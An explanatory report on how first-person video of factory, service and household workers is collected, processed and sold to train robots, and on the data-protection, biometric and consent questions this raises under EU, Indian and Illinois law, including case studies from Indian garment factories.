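# Recording physical workers to train robots: consent, ownership, licensing and provenance

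## How filmed work becomes training data for robots

Egocentric data means first-person video and sensor recordings, usually from a head-worn camera, that show what the wearer's hands do. Robot developers, the companies and laboratories that train robot control models, want very large amounts of it, and since 2025 a trade has grown to supply them. Collectors put cameras on sewing machinists, mechanics, cooks, cleaners and shopkeepers, then sell or publish the footage. The wearer is the worker with the camera, and a bystander is anyone else seen or heard in the recording, such as a colleague, a customer or a child in the next room.

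### Why robot developers want footage of hands

Developers of language models could start with text from the internet. The largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words), as Potter notes in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), and people wrote most of that text for other reasons. No comparable record exists of what people do with their hands. Bessemer, a venture capital firm, estimates that the world has roughly 300,000 hours of robot manipulation data.

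The older method is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task by remote control while the machine logs its camera images and joint positions. The recordings fit the robot because it made the movements itself, but they are slow to make, and every hour ties up a robot as well as an operator. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) reports that DROID, an academic teleoperation dataset, took 50 people 12 months to produce and came to 350 hours. It also cites an experiment in which people gave 1,400 demonstrations an hour with their own hands, against 135 an hour through a robot. The industry analyst Marco Wang told Yang, for *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, that when people do the task themselves, the only costs left are a recording device and hourly wages.

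The best evidence that robots can learn much from footage of human hands comes from Nvidia. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of egocentric video, then gave each the same small amount of robot practice on tasks such as rolling a shirt or drawing liquid into a syringe. The average completion score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose with the amount of footage from 0.30 to 0.71. The error in predicting hand movements followed the curve L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D), where D is the amount of footage. (The paper gives D in hours, but the formula then produces an impossible negative error above about 3,000 hours. It works if D is in thousands of hours.) Each doubling of the footage reduces the error by about 0.002, so each further reduction of that size takes twice as many additional hours as the one before, which partly explains the demand for footage.

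Later results are more mixed. In the real-robot tests of *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), success improved with every increase in footage up to 7,831 hours. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) held the robot data fixed and varied the amount of human footage, drawing on a pool of about 1,850 hours. More footage helped models predict wrist position but did little consistent good for wrist rotation or finger position. Success on simulated kitchen tasks rose from about 38% to 44% for one type of model and from 40% to 45% for another. *EgoStudy*'s pool is less than a tenth the size of Nvidia's, so the studies do not flatly contradict each other. Much of a machinist's skill is in her fingers, and it remains uncertain how much of that skill developers can get from video.

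### One hour of footage, from cap to robot

*RoboCap-10k* (Hughes, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Grounded Superintelligence and BitRobot produced their dataset. In each country, a local lead recruits employers, which sign a data agreement, and the workers sign a consent form. A garment worker, for example, then works a shift wearing a 250-gram hat with six cameras and two motion sensors. Every one to three days, staff copy the recordings to storage media, take them to a regional data centre and upload them.

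Software then turns the pictures into measurements. It corrects for cameras that have shifted slightly in the hat, because at 65 centimetres a one-pixel error changes a hand's estimated depth by about a centimetre, enough to make a gripper miss. It reconstructs the path of the head to distinguish head turns from arm movements. It also estimates hand-pose data, which give the position and shape of each hand in every frame, recorded as 21 points on the joints and fingertips, 30 times a second. On the company's own benchmark, these points are off by about 9 millimetres on average. The errors are largest at the moments robot developers most want to see, when fingers close around an object and disappear from view.

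Human annotators cut the recording into episodes, each showing one person at one recognisable task, and discard walking, idle time and blocked views. A second person reviews every cut. The median episode lasts 17.8 seconds, and an hour of finished footage contains about 138 episodes. A commercial AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, then captions each episode with the task ("cleans a small container") and the physical action at a given moment. Other software blurs the faces.

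Hub Labs, the company of Amirian and colleagues, records with phones strapped to the head and uses software to select the footage. The software drops recordings in which the hands are mostly out of frame and cuts out children, other people's faces and private documents. The first release contains no hand-pose data, so developers who want it have to compute it.

Much of the footage is never used to train robots. Yuan and colleagues kept about 1,850 hours out of some 18,000. The founder of Objectways, a collector with a large operation in the south Indian town of Karur, told Yang that about half of what contractors send in is usable. At those rates, an hour of filmed work yields roughly six to thirty minutes of training material. Most of the money may also go to processing. An unnamed industry expert cited in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026)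 estimated that preparing an hour of footage costs 500 to 700 yuan, while filming it costs about 100. This is a single source, but the estimate is believable given the amount of work that processing involves.

The robot developer carries out the next step. Zheng and colleagues convert the 21 points into joint angles for a particular robot hand with 22 independently moving joints, as if the robot had made the movement. The model receives a video frame and an instruction and predicts the next short run of wrist and finger motion. Training adjusts its parameters to narrow the gap between that prediction and what the worker's hands did. Video alone is not enough, so the developers add about 50 hours of human and 4 hours of robot recordings of matching tabletop tasks, and then robot demonstrations of each specific job, usually 100. The garment worker's hour ends up as a tiny adjustment to parameters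 that thousands of other hours also shaped. The clip itself remains on the servers of the collector and of every customer who has a copy.

易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, divides the companies into device makers, data firms that recruit people to wear the devices and process the footage, and robot developers who buy it. The buyers increasingly do all three jobs themselves, 易 notes. When they rely on other firms, the wearers may have no way to find out who the buyers are. Shao reports in *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (2026) that the San Francisco collector Memories.ai counts three of the top five AI laboratories among its customers but will not name them, citing non-disclosure agreements.

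### Four ways of getting the footage

Collectors obtain recordings under four main arrangements, and the legal position of everyone in the frame depends heavily on which one applies.

Many wearers are employees on a paid shift. In the RoboCap-10k collection, participation is voluntary, wearers get something on top of their wages, and the hat is the only change to their working day. Reporters have found worse arrangements elsewhere. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran packing aprons at a textile factory in Karur with a GoPro on her head. She was wearing it for the third time, because she had been told to, and learned from the reporter what the recordings were for. In the Chinese garment factory that 易 describes, management offered a small hourly supplement and nearly everyone soon wore a camera. Similar headsets appeared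 in 2026 at an Indian factory of the clothing manufacturer Pearl Global.

Other wearers are service workers in customers' homes, where the bystanders are the household that booked the service. Human Archive, a Silicon Valley startup, supplies camera caps to Indian businesses in home services, hotels and restaurants (Chowdhry, 2026, *Human Archive*). The company had more than 1,000 headsets in use by May 2026, according to Tech Edition's *Human Archive bets on India's gig economy*, and had turned to smaller partners after better-known home-service platforms resisted.

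People also film their own work for pay without going through an employer, as Hub Labs' contributors do. The staffing company Instawork gave headband-mounted iPhones to grocers and tailors in a Bengaluru market on a spoken agreement, as Kava found in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*. The Californian firm Micro1 has about 4,000 people in 71 countries recording their household chores for at least ten hours a week each. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, runs a similar scheme through an app called Index, which had collected 37.5 million clips by October 2026.

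Finally, some companies film workers in staged studios. Instawork has advertised salaried jobs in a Bengaluru "Airbnb / Kitchen Setup", where workers follow a script, narrate their actions and repeat the same task for a whole shift. Objectways has fitted out a floor in Karur as a three-bedroom house with a fake kitchen.

It is easiest to get everyone's agreement in a studio, where no bystanders are filmed by accident, but studio footage offers little of the variety developers most want. Amirian and colleagues cite experiments in which a robot's success in new places kept rising with the number of environments in the training data, while extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. Yuan and colleagues found that models trained on a single tabletop dataset made errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as those of models trained on a similar amount of mixed footage. Developers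 therefore have a commercial reason to want footage from real workshops, shops and kitchens, where bystanders may be filmed. Objectways and Instawork each use more than one arrangement, so a buyer cannot tell from the collector's name alone which one produced a given clip.

### How much footage there is

Four published datasets come up repeatedly as test cases. The figures for the two Build AI datasets come from Amirian and colleagues, who compiled them from the company's dataset pages.

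| Dataset | Year | Hours | Who wore the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric-10K (Build AI) | 2025 | 10,000 | Factory workers, 4.7 hours each on average |
| Egocentric-100K (Build AI) | 2025 | 100,405 | Manual workers, 7.1 hours each on average |
| HubEgo-100K, first release (Hub Labs) | 2026 | 10,124 | 12,227 contributors, 50 minutes each on average |
| RoboCap-10k (Grounded Superintelligence and BitRobot) | 2026 | 10,000 | Employees on shift in 11 countries |

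Build AI gives no count of workers, but its averages imply roughly 2,100 people in its smaller dataset and 14,200 in its larger one. HubEgo-100K is named for its target size, and its first release is about a tenth of that. Workplaces account for 83% of the hours in that release and households for the rest. RoboCap-10k covers 11 countries, but India and the Philippines supply about two thirds of its hours, and six of the countries supply less than 1% each.

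Private holdings are much larger. Nvidia released 100,000 hours in November 2026 from an internal stock of one million (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). Memories.ai reports a million hours in its platform's first month. The Chinese retailer JD.com announced in April 2026 that it would gather 10 million hours within two years and enlist up to 600,000 people. In South Korea, 조 (2026) reported in *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화* that one American customer was asking the video-analysis firm TwelveLabs to analyze at least 7.3 million hours a year. These totals can't be added together because some count raw footage and others count finished clips.

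Some forecasts are even higher. According to Kava, the investment firm Stellaris Venture Partners estimates that robotics laboratories will need at least 100 million hours of egocentric footage within two to three years, and perhaps as many as 1 billion. This is an industry estimate, and its wide range suggests great uncertainty. Even the low end is about 250 times the amount used for Nvidia's GR00T 2 robot model, which 易 puts at more than 400,000 hours. On a panel that appears in Huxiu's *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026), the robotics executive Peng Pai said that many such targets come from experience or from converting the token counts of language models into hours, and that nobody can yet confirm or refute them. JD.com's plan does suggest that companies intend to collect tens of millions of hours.

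The market forecasts also warrant caution. Yang cites market researchers who expect data collection and labelling to be worth at least $10 billion by 2030, while Counterpoint Research projects $10 billion for India alone by that year.

### What the law has to sort out

Two data protection laws matter most for this footage. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 (DPDP Act) is the general data protection law in the country where much of the filming happens.

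Both laws put most duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data are used, called a "data fiduciary" in the Indian law. A controller needs a legal basis for using the data, such as the person's consent or, under the GDPR, a contract or the controller's legitimate interest. In the garment worker's case, the employer lets the cameras in, the collector decides what to record and sell, and the developer decides what to train, so more than one of them may be a controller. Hughes and colleagues assign compliance with local labour and privacy law to the partner in each country. Under the GDPR, though, the controller is whoever actually makes the decisions, whatever the contract provides.

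Cases like Kirubakaran's raise several questions. Are pictures of her hands, without her face, personal data? Could she have refused when told at work to wear the camera? May an employer film her, or pass on video it took to supervise her? Should she decide alone, or together with her colleagues? If she had been filmed in a customer's kitchen, whose permission would the collector have needed? Someone presumably owns the recording, but it is less clear whether anyone owns the practised movement it shows, or what rights a licence can give a robot developer if the wearer never agreed. A buyer on another continent would need some record to tell her clip from a willing participant's. And if a robot ends up packing the aprons, what should she have been paid?

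## When footage of working hands is personal data

A camera on Shoba Kirubakaran's head films her hands and the aprons she packs, but not normally her face. Data protection law covers that footage only if someone can work out whose hands they are. If nobody can, the collector needs no legal basis for selling it and does not have to notify her, give her a copy or delete it. Collectors therefore have a strong incentive to call their footage anonymous, and some Indian experts agree that it is. The collector's own files are almost never anonymous, but a cleaned copy held by a robot developer may be.

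### How the laws define an identifiable person

The GDPR covers people who can be identified indirectly as well as directly. Its examples of identifiers include names, identification numbers and features of a person's body. Recital 26 of the preamble counts only the means of identification that the controller or another person is "reasonably likely" to use. Mondaq's *Major contributions by the CJEU on the concepts of pseudonymisation* quotes the relevant factors, which include the cost, the time needed and the available technology. Footage can therefore become identifiable as recognition software improves.

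India's DPDP Act defines personal data more briefly, as data about an individual "who is identifiable by or in relation to such data". The words "in relation to" seem broad enough to cover a clip that identifies a worker only when combined with a factory's register. The Act does not specify who must be able to identify her. Pasi (2026) notes in *Egocentric Data Collection and India's Governance Gap* that it also has no explicit test for when processed footage stops being personal. Under the timetable that the Indian government published in November 2025, the Act's main duties take effect in May 2027, so they did not apply when collectors filmed workers in 2026.

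Illinois has a narrower and harsher law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It protects only retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of "hand or face geometry", and it expressly excludes photographs. A company needs a written release before it collects any of these identifiers, and it may not sell them even with permission. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over a deliberate or reckless one.

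Each law also has a territorial limit. The Illinois act applies to conduct mainly in Illinois, so it does not protect a machinist in Karur. The GDPR binds a company established in the EU wherever the filmed people live. It binds companies elsewhere only if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A German robot developer that trains on footage of Indian workers therefore has to consider the GDPR, while an American developer with no EU establishment usually does not.

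### The same clip in different hands

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, wound up Banco Popular Español. It invited the former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share their comments with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, agreed, and the SRB challenged the decision in court.

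In EDPS v SRB, the EU's highest court held that pseudonymised data, meaning data with the names replaced by codes, are not personal data for everyone in every case (Court of Justice of the EU, press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). If the recipient has no realistic way to identify the person from the code, the data may not be personal for that recipient. The Spanish law firm Garrigues gives the example of a code that can be personal data for company A, which can look it up, but not for company B, which can't.

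The SRB still lost on the duty to inform. The judges held that this duty arises when the controller collects the data, so identifiability must be assessed at that moment and from the controller's perspective. The SRB should have told people about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The case concerned the separate regulation for EU institutions, but the judges called its definition of personal data essentially identical to the GDPR's, so their findings also apply to the GDPR, according to the Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025).

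A footage collector is in the SRB's position because it holds the list that connects codes to people. A robot developer that buys coded clips is in roughly Deloitte's position. Under the GDPR, the collector must therefore tell wearers about its customers even if it removes the names before selling the clips. The GDPR may not apply to the developer's copy, provided that the developer really cannot identify the wearers.

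That reasoning works less well for a dataset on a public website. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the Court of Justice held that impersonal data can become personal when the holder passes them to someone with the means to identify the person. Anyone can download RoboCap-10k, and Hub Labs approves requests for HubEgo-100K automatically, so the wearers' supervisors and workmates can get both datasets. They are much better placed than an engineer in California to recognise a workbench.

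The GDPR's definition of personal data had not changed by late November 2026. The European Commission's package of November 2025 would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Commission's draft would have made the definition depend on who holds the data. The governments of the member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition and added an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission. On 17 November, netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) still described the GDPR changes as planned, and cited a European Trade Union Institute study predicting that they would weaken employees' rights over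 their data.

### Raw video logged against a worker's ID

Raw video is most clearly personal data when a log links each camera to its wearer. At the Pearl Global garment factory, visiting executives wrote each camera's serial number next to the wearer's factory ID, according to Scroll's *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers*. The GDPR lists an identification number as an example of an identifier, so the footage is personal data for anyone who holds that log or can easily get it. The Indian definition gives the same result.

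But Astha Kapoor, co-founder of the Aapti Institute, a research firm in Bengaluru, told Scroll that it doesn't matter whose hand is making the cloth, because nobody can trace one person's data to a model and then to the person the model harms. A robot that replaces machinists has learned from thousands of them, and the machinist who loses her job may never have worn a camera. Kapoor concludes that the footage is "outside the remit of personal data and quite ungoverned at the moment", and that workers need collective rights over it.

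Pasi replies that the recordings carry IDs linked to the wearers, so at the point of collection they probably fall under the DPDP Act. The uncertainty begins later, once the company has pooled and anonymised them. (Pasi also attributes to Kapoor the view that parts of the collection process may come under the Act, so her position may be narrower than the quotation suggests.)

Pasi has the better reading of the law, because the definitions depend on whether a person is identifiable and neither requires tracing a harm back to her. The collector's own sales material also weakens the claim that nobody knows whose hands these are. In a sample productivity report, Egolab, the company behind the Pearl Global cameras, singled out the wearer of "CAM 02" for the time colleagues spent chatting nearby. Kapoor's argument is stronger as a criticism of the law, because a machinist who obtains her own clips,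 or has them deleted, does not affect a robot trained on everyone else's.

Raw video probably falls outside the Illinois act because the act excludes photographs. That changes when someone runs software on the video to measure the hands.

### Face-blurred video

Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, gives the strongest version of the industry's position in *Indians training robots who may take over*. He says that once a company blurs the faces, only hands and motion remain, and these are not personal data under the DPDP Act. He does not explain why hands and motion can't identify a person, and he treats the economic effects on India as the real problem.

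The law firm CMS takes a stricter view of the GDPR in *Data protection and Physical AI*. It says that removing identifying details makes data anonymous only if the raw version no longer exists, and that otherwise the data are merely pseudonymised. After EDPS v SRB, this is clearly right for whoever keeps the raw version, but less clearly so for a buyer who never sees it. Hughes and colleagues state that they do not distribute the unblurred originals of RoboCap-10k, which is a weaker promise than destroying them.

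Software also has to find faces before it can blur them. Ordinary face detectors are trained on photographs taken at eye level, but a camera on a hat films people from above, at the distorted edge of a fisheye lens, and often behind a tool. Hughes and colleagues trained their own detector on about 1,000 hours of their footage in which people had marked the faces. They tested it against RetinaFace, a standard detector, on 1,336 faces from recordings not used in training. The table shows the share of faces each detector found. A detector wrongly marks 0.05 patches per frame as faces at the release setting and 0.2 at the looser setting.

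| Faces in the test | New detector, release setting | New detector, looser setting | RetinaFace, release setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,336 | 77.3% | 87.7% | 25.1% |
| Smallest (24 to 32 pixels) | 51.1% | 69.8% | 1.4% |
| Seen by the eye-level cameras | 78.9% | 88.8% | 1.7% |
| In the outer quarter of the image | 71.2% | 85.1% | 15.8% |

At the release setting, the new detector missed about 303 of the 1,336 faces, while RetinaFace missed about 1,001. The looser setting would have cut the new detector's misses to about 164, but the company chose the stricter one because each false alarm blurs something else, often the hands or the object they are holding. RoboCap-10k contains about 6.5 billion camera frames, so if the test rates hold throughout, the stricter setting wrongly blurs about 325 million patches instead of 1.3 billion. The extra blurring would have made the footage less useful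 to robot developers, but avoiding it left more faces visible.

The test counted a face as found when the detector's box and the human-drawn box overlapped by 30% of their combined area. Requiring 50% overlap lowers the share found to 73.4%, so some of the "found" faces had poorly fitting boxes. However, the software enlarges every box by 15%. It also links the detections into tracks and carries the blur forwards and backwards along each one, so a face stays covered when the detector loses it for a moment. Tracking cannot cover a face that the detector never finds, such as that of a distant colleague who stays small throughout. The finished video's miss rate is probably below 23%, but Hughes and colleagues give no figure for it.

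Blurring a face can also leave enough information to identify the person. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) trained ordinary neural networks to recognise people whose faces had been pixelated or blurred with YouTube's tool. The attack needs other pictures of the people it might identify, which an employer would have but a stranger would not.

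Hub Labs cuts scenes out instead of blurring them. Amirian and colleagues have AI models inspect one frame every two to six seconds for children, faces and private text, including screens and licence plates. If a child is flagged in even one frame, the software cuts the scene with a five-second margin. For faces and text, it cuts wherever two or more inspected frames in a row are flagged. If only one is flagged, the company withholds the whole segment. It also drops recordings in which faces fill much of the picture and recordings of care work performed on another person, and removes audio and location data.

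Cutting removes clothing, posture and surroundings as well as the face, so it protects a detected bystander better than blurring does. But at 30 frames a second, the models inspect only one frame in 60 to 180, so a face that appears for one second has between a one-in-two and a one-in-six chance of being in an inspected frame. Amirian and colleagues publish no miss rate, so readers can't tell from the published figures whether cutting or blurring leaves more faces visible.

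### What the video reveals about the wearer

Both methods mostly protect bystanders. The wearer's face rarely appeared in the footage, except in the occasional mirror, so Narendran's argument depends on whether hands, movement and surroundings can be used to identify her.

*EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much first-person video reveals about the person wearing the camera. It used research collections that include both first-person video and outside footage of the same people. In three of its seven tasks, software had to infer the wearer's gender, race and age group from first-person clips. In the other four, it had to match a clip to other footage of the same wearer, filmed either from her own head or by an outside camera, and to find the place and the moment that a clip showed. General-purpose AI models with no training on these tasks recovered identity, scene, gender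 and race with 70 to 80% accuracy. *EgoPrivacy* also introduced an attack that searches a pool of outside footage for the wearer and then infers her characteristics from the images it finds, which made the guesses about gender, race and age more accurate.

The gender percentages are less alarming than they look because a random guess is right about half the time. The identity tests required a match within a collection that contained the right answer, which is much easier than naming a stranger. But a factory with security cameras has such a collection, and one Pearl Global worker asked why the visitors didn't use the cameras already in the building. The employer, at least, could probably re-identify much of the footage.

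Head movements can also identify a person. In *An Egocentric Look at Video Photographer Identity*, Hoshen and Peleg (2016) recognised camera wearers from a few seconds of walking with over 90% accuracy, compared with 3% for guessing. RoboCap-10k includes the path of the wearer's head, and HubEgo-100K includes the phone's motion readings about 100 times a second. RoboCap's annotators discard walking between work points, which removes the movement that Hoshen and Peleg used. It is an open question whether a seated machinist's head movements are as distinctive.

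Using the same code for all of a contributor's clips increases the harm if someone recognises her in one of them. Hub Labs gives each contributor a pseudonymous code that links all her episodes, and its catalogue also gives recording dates and phone models. Someone who recognises a ring, a workbench or a home in one clip can therefore find the rest of that person's clips in seconds. One contributor supplied 22.3 hours of footage. Researchers need the codes to avoid putting one person's clips in both the training and the test data. A collector could reduce the risk by giving each contributor a different code for each customer.

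### Hand-pose data that include hand shape

Hand-pose data can describe the shape of a worker's hand, even though they are only numbers and look more anonymous than video. RoboCap-10k provides them in the format of MANO, a digital hand model with one set of values for how the joints bend and another for the shape of the hand, such as the length and thickness of the fingers. Deleting the shape values would not remove the finger lengths, because the dataset also gives 21 hand points in real-world units, and the distance between two neighbouring joints is the length of the bone.

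Employers have long used hand-measuring readers on factory time clocks, usually to check that a worker was who she claimed to be, since hands are not distinctive enough to pick one person out of a large population. The published measurements are also crude. Hughes and colleagues report an average error of 4.5 millimetres in the position of the hand points after correcting for placement, rotation and overall size. Adult hand length varies by only about a centimetre around the average, so a single frame would do little to identify the wearer. But bone lengths stay the same from frame to frame, so averaging thousands of frames should remove much of the random error. I estimate that such data could narrow down the candidates on a sewing line of thirty people but could not find one worker among ten thousand. RoboCap-10k's published accuracy tests do not measure this.

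Under the GDPR, biometric data are the results of technical processing that allow or confirm someone's unique identification. The strict rules for sensitive data apply to them only when a controller uses them to uniquely identify someone. CMS says those rules don't cover robots that detect a person without recognising her, and the same reasoning applies to a developer who wants to teach a robot to grip a zip. Hand-pose data can still be ordinary personal data. CMS counts the joint readings from a robot that an employee guides by hand as personal data, because they record the employee's movements. Hand-pose data linked to a worker's code record her movements more closely than those joint readings do.

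The DPDP Act has no special category for biometric data. India's 2011 data security rules, which the Act will replace when its main provisions take effect, mention "hand measurements", but only for authentication.

Illinois poses the greatest legal risk for this kind of data because its Biometric Information Privacy Act covers a "scan of hand or face geometry", which is a fair description of what the software produces. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal judge in Illinois held that a face template can fall under the act even when a company makes it from a photograph, so collectors cannot safely argue that the act doesn't apply because they started from video. Collectors have a better defence in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), where a federal appeals court ruled that the numerical "face signatures" Facebook made of people without accounts fell outside the act because they could not identify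 anyone. But a collector that keeps a register of its wearers is in a weaker position than Meta was, because Facebook had no names to attach to those signatures.

### The trained model

A robot developer that deletes its footage and keeps only the trained model may still be subject to the GDPR. According to CMS's summary of a December 2024 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The GDPR applies to the model if someone can extract personal data from its parameters or if it reproduces them in its output. The Board considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of either is insignificant, given the means people are reasonably likely to use.

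The result probably depends on what the model produces. A control model like the one Zheng and colleagues trained outputs wrist and finger motion for a robot. Before training, they convert the wearer's hand motion to a robot hand's joint angles, which discards most of the wearer's proportions, and it is hard to see how anyone could identify a particular machinist from the way a robot folds a shirt. Models that generate video are riskier. Amirian and colleagues list video prediction among the uses of HubEgo-100K, and Hughes and colleagues offer RoboCap-10k for "world models", which predict what a scene will look like next. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) recovered near-copies of individual training photographs from image generators, mostly ones that appeared many times in the training data. RoboCap's producers remove duplicate episodes,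 which should reduce that risk, although a wearer who sews the same seam all day still supplies many near-duplicates.

The Illinois act also forbids companies to "otherwise profit from" biometric identifiers. In *Vance v. Microsoft* (2021), a federal judge in Seattle read this ban as covering companies that give others access to biometric data in return for something of value, and rejected a claim over Microsoft's use of a dataset of facial measurements to improve its products. On that reading, a developer who trains a model on hand scans is less likely to violate the ban than the collector who sold the scans.

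## What valid consent from a worker requires

Footage that can identify a worker is personal data, so whoever decides to record and sell it needs a legal basis. Collectors usually cite the worker's consent. Egolab, the Indian startup whose cameras appeared at the Pearl Global garment factory, told manufacturers that their workers opt in. Hughes and colleagues report that every wearer in RoboCap-10k signed a form. A signature does not always show valid consent, and the workers whom reporters interviewed at Indian factories in 2026 did not remember anyone asking for one.

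### The parts of consent

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) distinguishes two meanings of "informed consent". In the first, a person intentionally authorises an act, with a substantial understanding of it and without anyone else controlling her choice. In the second, informed consent is whatever a hospital or a court accepts as consent, typically a signed form. A worker who signs a page she cannot read has consented only in the second sense.

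Faden and Beauchamp wrote about medicine and research, but the GDPR sets similar requirements for personal data. It defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, and Article 7 and the preamble add detail. Together, the two accounts give five things to check: information, understanding, voluntariness, specific scope and freedom to withdraw.

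Under recital 42 of the GDPR, the person must at least know who the controller is and what it wants the data for. The European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 05/2020 on consent add that the person must also know the type of data and the right to withdraw. If other controllers want to rely on the same consent, the request must name them too. Memories.ai keeps its customers' names secret, so those customers could not rely on a wearer's consent and would need another legal basis.

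A worker can understand what she is consenting to only if the information reaches her. Article 7 requires plain language and a request kept separate from other matters, so a clause deep in an employment contract is not enough. Faden and Beauchamp set a higher standard, that she should understand whatever facts matter to her decision. For a machinist, those surely include the chance that a robot will learn her job, which the Board's minimum list omits.

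Faden and Beauchamp hold that a choice is not voluntary if someone controls it by a credible threat or by manipulation, which includes deception. Persuading someone with good reasons leaves the choice voluntary. Under the GDPR, the worker must have a genuine choice and be able to refuse without detriment. Recital 43 rules out consent where a clear imbalance between the parties makes a free choice unlikely. Article 7 also weighs against consent when a contract is conditional on agreeing to data use that the contract does not need, such as head-camera recording for a job packing aprons.

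Consent covers only the purposes the controller stated. Under recital 43 of the GDPR, consent is presumed not to be freely given if the person cannot agree to one use and refuse another where separate choices would be appropriate. For example, a machinist could reasonably agree to be filmed for a time study but refuse the sale of the footage.

A worker may withdraw her consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Uses of the recording before she withdrew remain lawful. The collector may be unable to retrieve every copy of a clip it has already published.

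The controller must also be able to prove that the worker consented, so relying on a casual spoken "yes" is legally risky, even if the worker meant it.

### The cameras at Pearl Global and Pearl Apparel

In the spring of 2026, two unrelated garment manufacturers near Delhi, Pearl Global and Pearl Apparel, had their workers wear Egolab's cameras. Scroll interviewed workers at Pearl Global's factory in Gurugram. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026), which openDemocracy first published, adds interviews with 20 workers at Pearl Global and at Pearl Apparel, a firm of 500 to 600 people, and quotes managers from both. Two teenagers founded Egolab in January 2026, and Build AI, the American company behind the Egocentric-10K and Egocentric-100K datasets, bought it in March.

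In its pitch deck for manufacturers, Egolab promised that workers opt in voluntarily and "can withdraw anytime". Its documents describe 100 to 1,000 "volunteers" in every factory, who would feel valued for contributing to AI. Egolab also said it complied with the DPDP Act, which was easy to claim because the Act's consent rules were more than a year from taking effect. In exchange for access, the factory owner would get a free report on how efficiently the workers used their time.

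The workers heard several explanations for the recording, none of which involved robots. At Pearl Global, the visiting executives said they wanted to find out what people did during their shifts and for how long. A supervisor there told Sonu Kumar, a young tailor, that it was for "training", but did not say whose. (The India Forum changed the workers' names.) Human resources staff at Pearl Apparel said that clients would see the quality of the sewing and place more orders, which would lead to pay rises. One HR manager there admitted that senior management had not shared the purpose, so the staff told workers it was for training future employees. The camera teams said they were calculating output and time. This was partly true, because Egolab did offer efficiency reports, but it left out Egolab's business, which was selling the footage.

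The workers at Pearl Global told Scroll that nobody had sought their consent, verbally or in writing. Arnav Kabra, Egolab's head of business operations, replied that the company did get consent for the use of the device, but "in our own way". He did not explain what he meant, and neither Egolab nor Pearl Global answered written questions. He claimed consent only for wearing the camera, not for selling the recordings.

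Egolab could have recorded who agreed, and to what, in the log that matched cameras to factory IDs, so the missing paperwork is harder to excuse. Neither Scroll nor The India Forum mentions a consent form.

The accounts also differ on how long the filming lasted, which a written agreement would have settled. Scroll's workers described a week in early April, with cameras on from 10 am to 4 pm. The India Forum reports two weeks in late March and early April, and a master tailor at Pearl Apparel said the team came around 9 am and collected the devices at 5:30 pm. Scroll's workers were partly repeating what the executives had announced, so both accounts could be right. In that case, the filming at Pearl Global ran past its announced end without anyone asking the workers for consent again.

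Workers started to resist within days. The camera batteries heated up near their temples and gave some of them headaches. One worker sometimes switched the camera off because it recorded every conversation with a spouse on the same floor. Ankush Yadav, a tailor at Pearl Apparel, and his friends pried open the cameras, put the memory cards in their phones and found three-minute clips of their hands and their conversations. Egolab's documents promise to blur faces and mute voices, but only in the data it passes on. When a manager repeated the official explanation, workers told him the recordings were for AI.

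Veena Devi, also at Pearl Apparel, kept taking the camera off because it hurt her head, and her supervisor kept telling her to put it back on. Other workers removed theirs to go to the toilet and did not put them on again. Senior managers phoned middle managers to ask why people weren't wearing the cameras for the whole shift. One middle manager said no worker wore one for all eight hours.

Workers at Pearl Global also stopped work twice in April over wages. After they returned, they cooperated less and less with the filming, which ended at both factories a day or two later. The video of the cameras had gone viral the same month, so it is hard to tell whether the workers' resistance, the strikes or the publicity ended the trial.

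These accounts come from a few anonymous workers, whom the reporters did not choose at random. But two outlets found the same pattern, and the managers' own statements support it. The clearest evidence that the missing information mattered is Kumar's statement that he would have preferred not to wear the camera if he had known the footage was for training a robot.

### Three other cases

Six months after the Pearl story became public, NPR watched three men hand out GoPros and smart glasses at Texworth, a textile company in Karur. Shoba Kirubakaran has worked there for ten years and earns $90 a month. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said of the recording's purpose. She had worn a camera twice before, but following an instruction repeatedly doesn't amount to consent. She also told NPR that this was the only job she knew how to do, which would make it risky to refuse her employer's instruction.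 NPR adds that some workers elsewhere sign up because collectors pay them by the hour.

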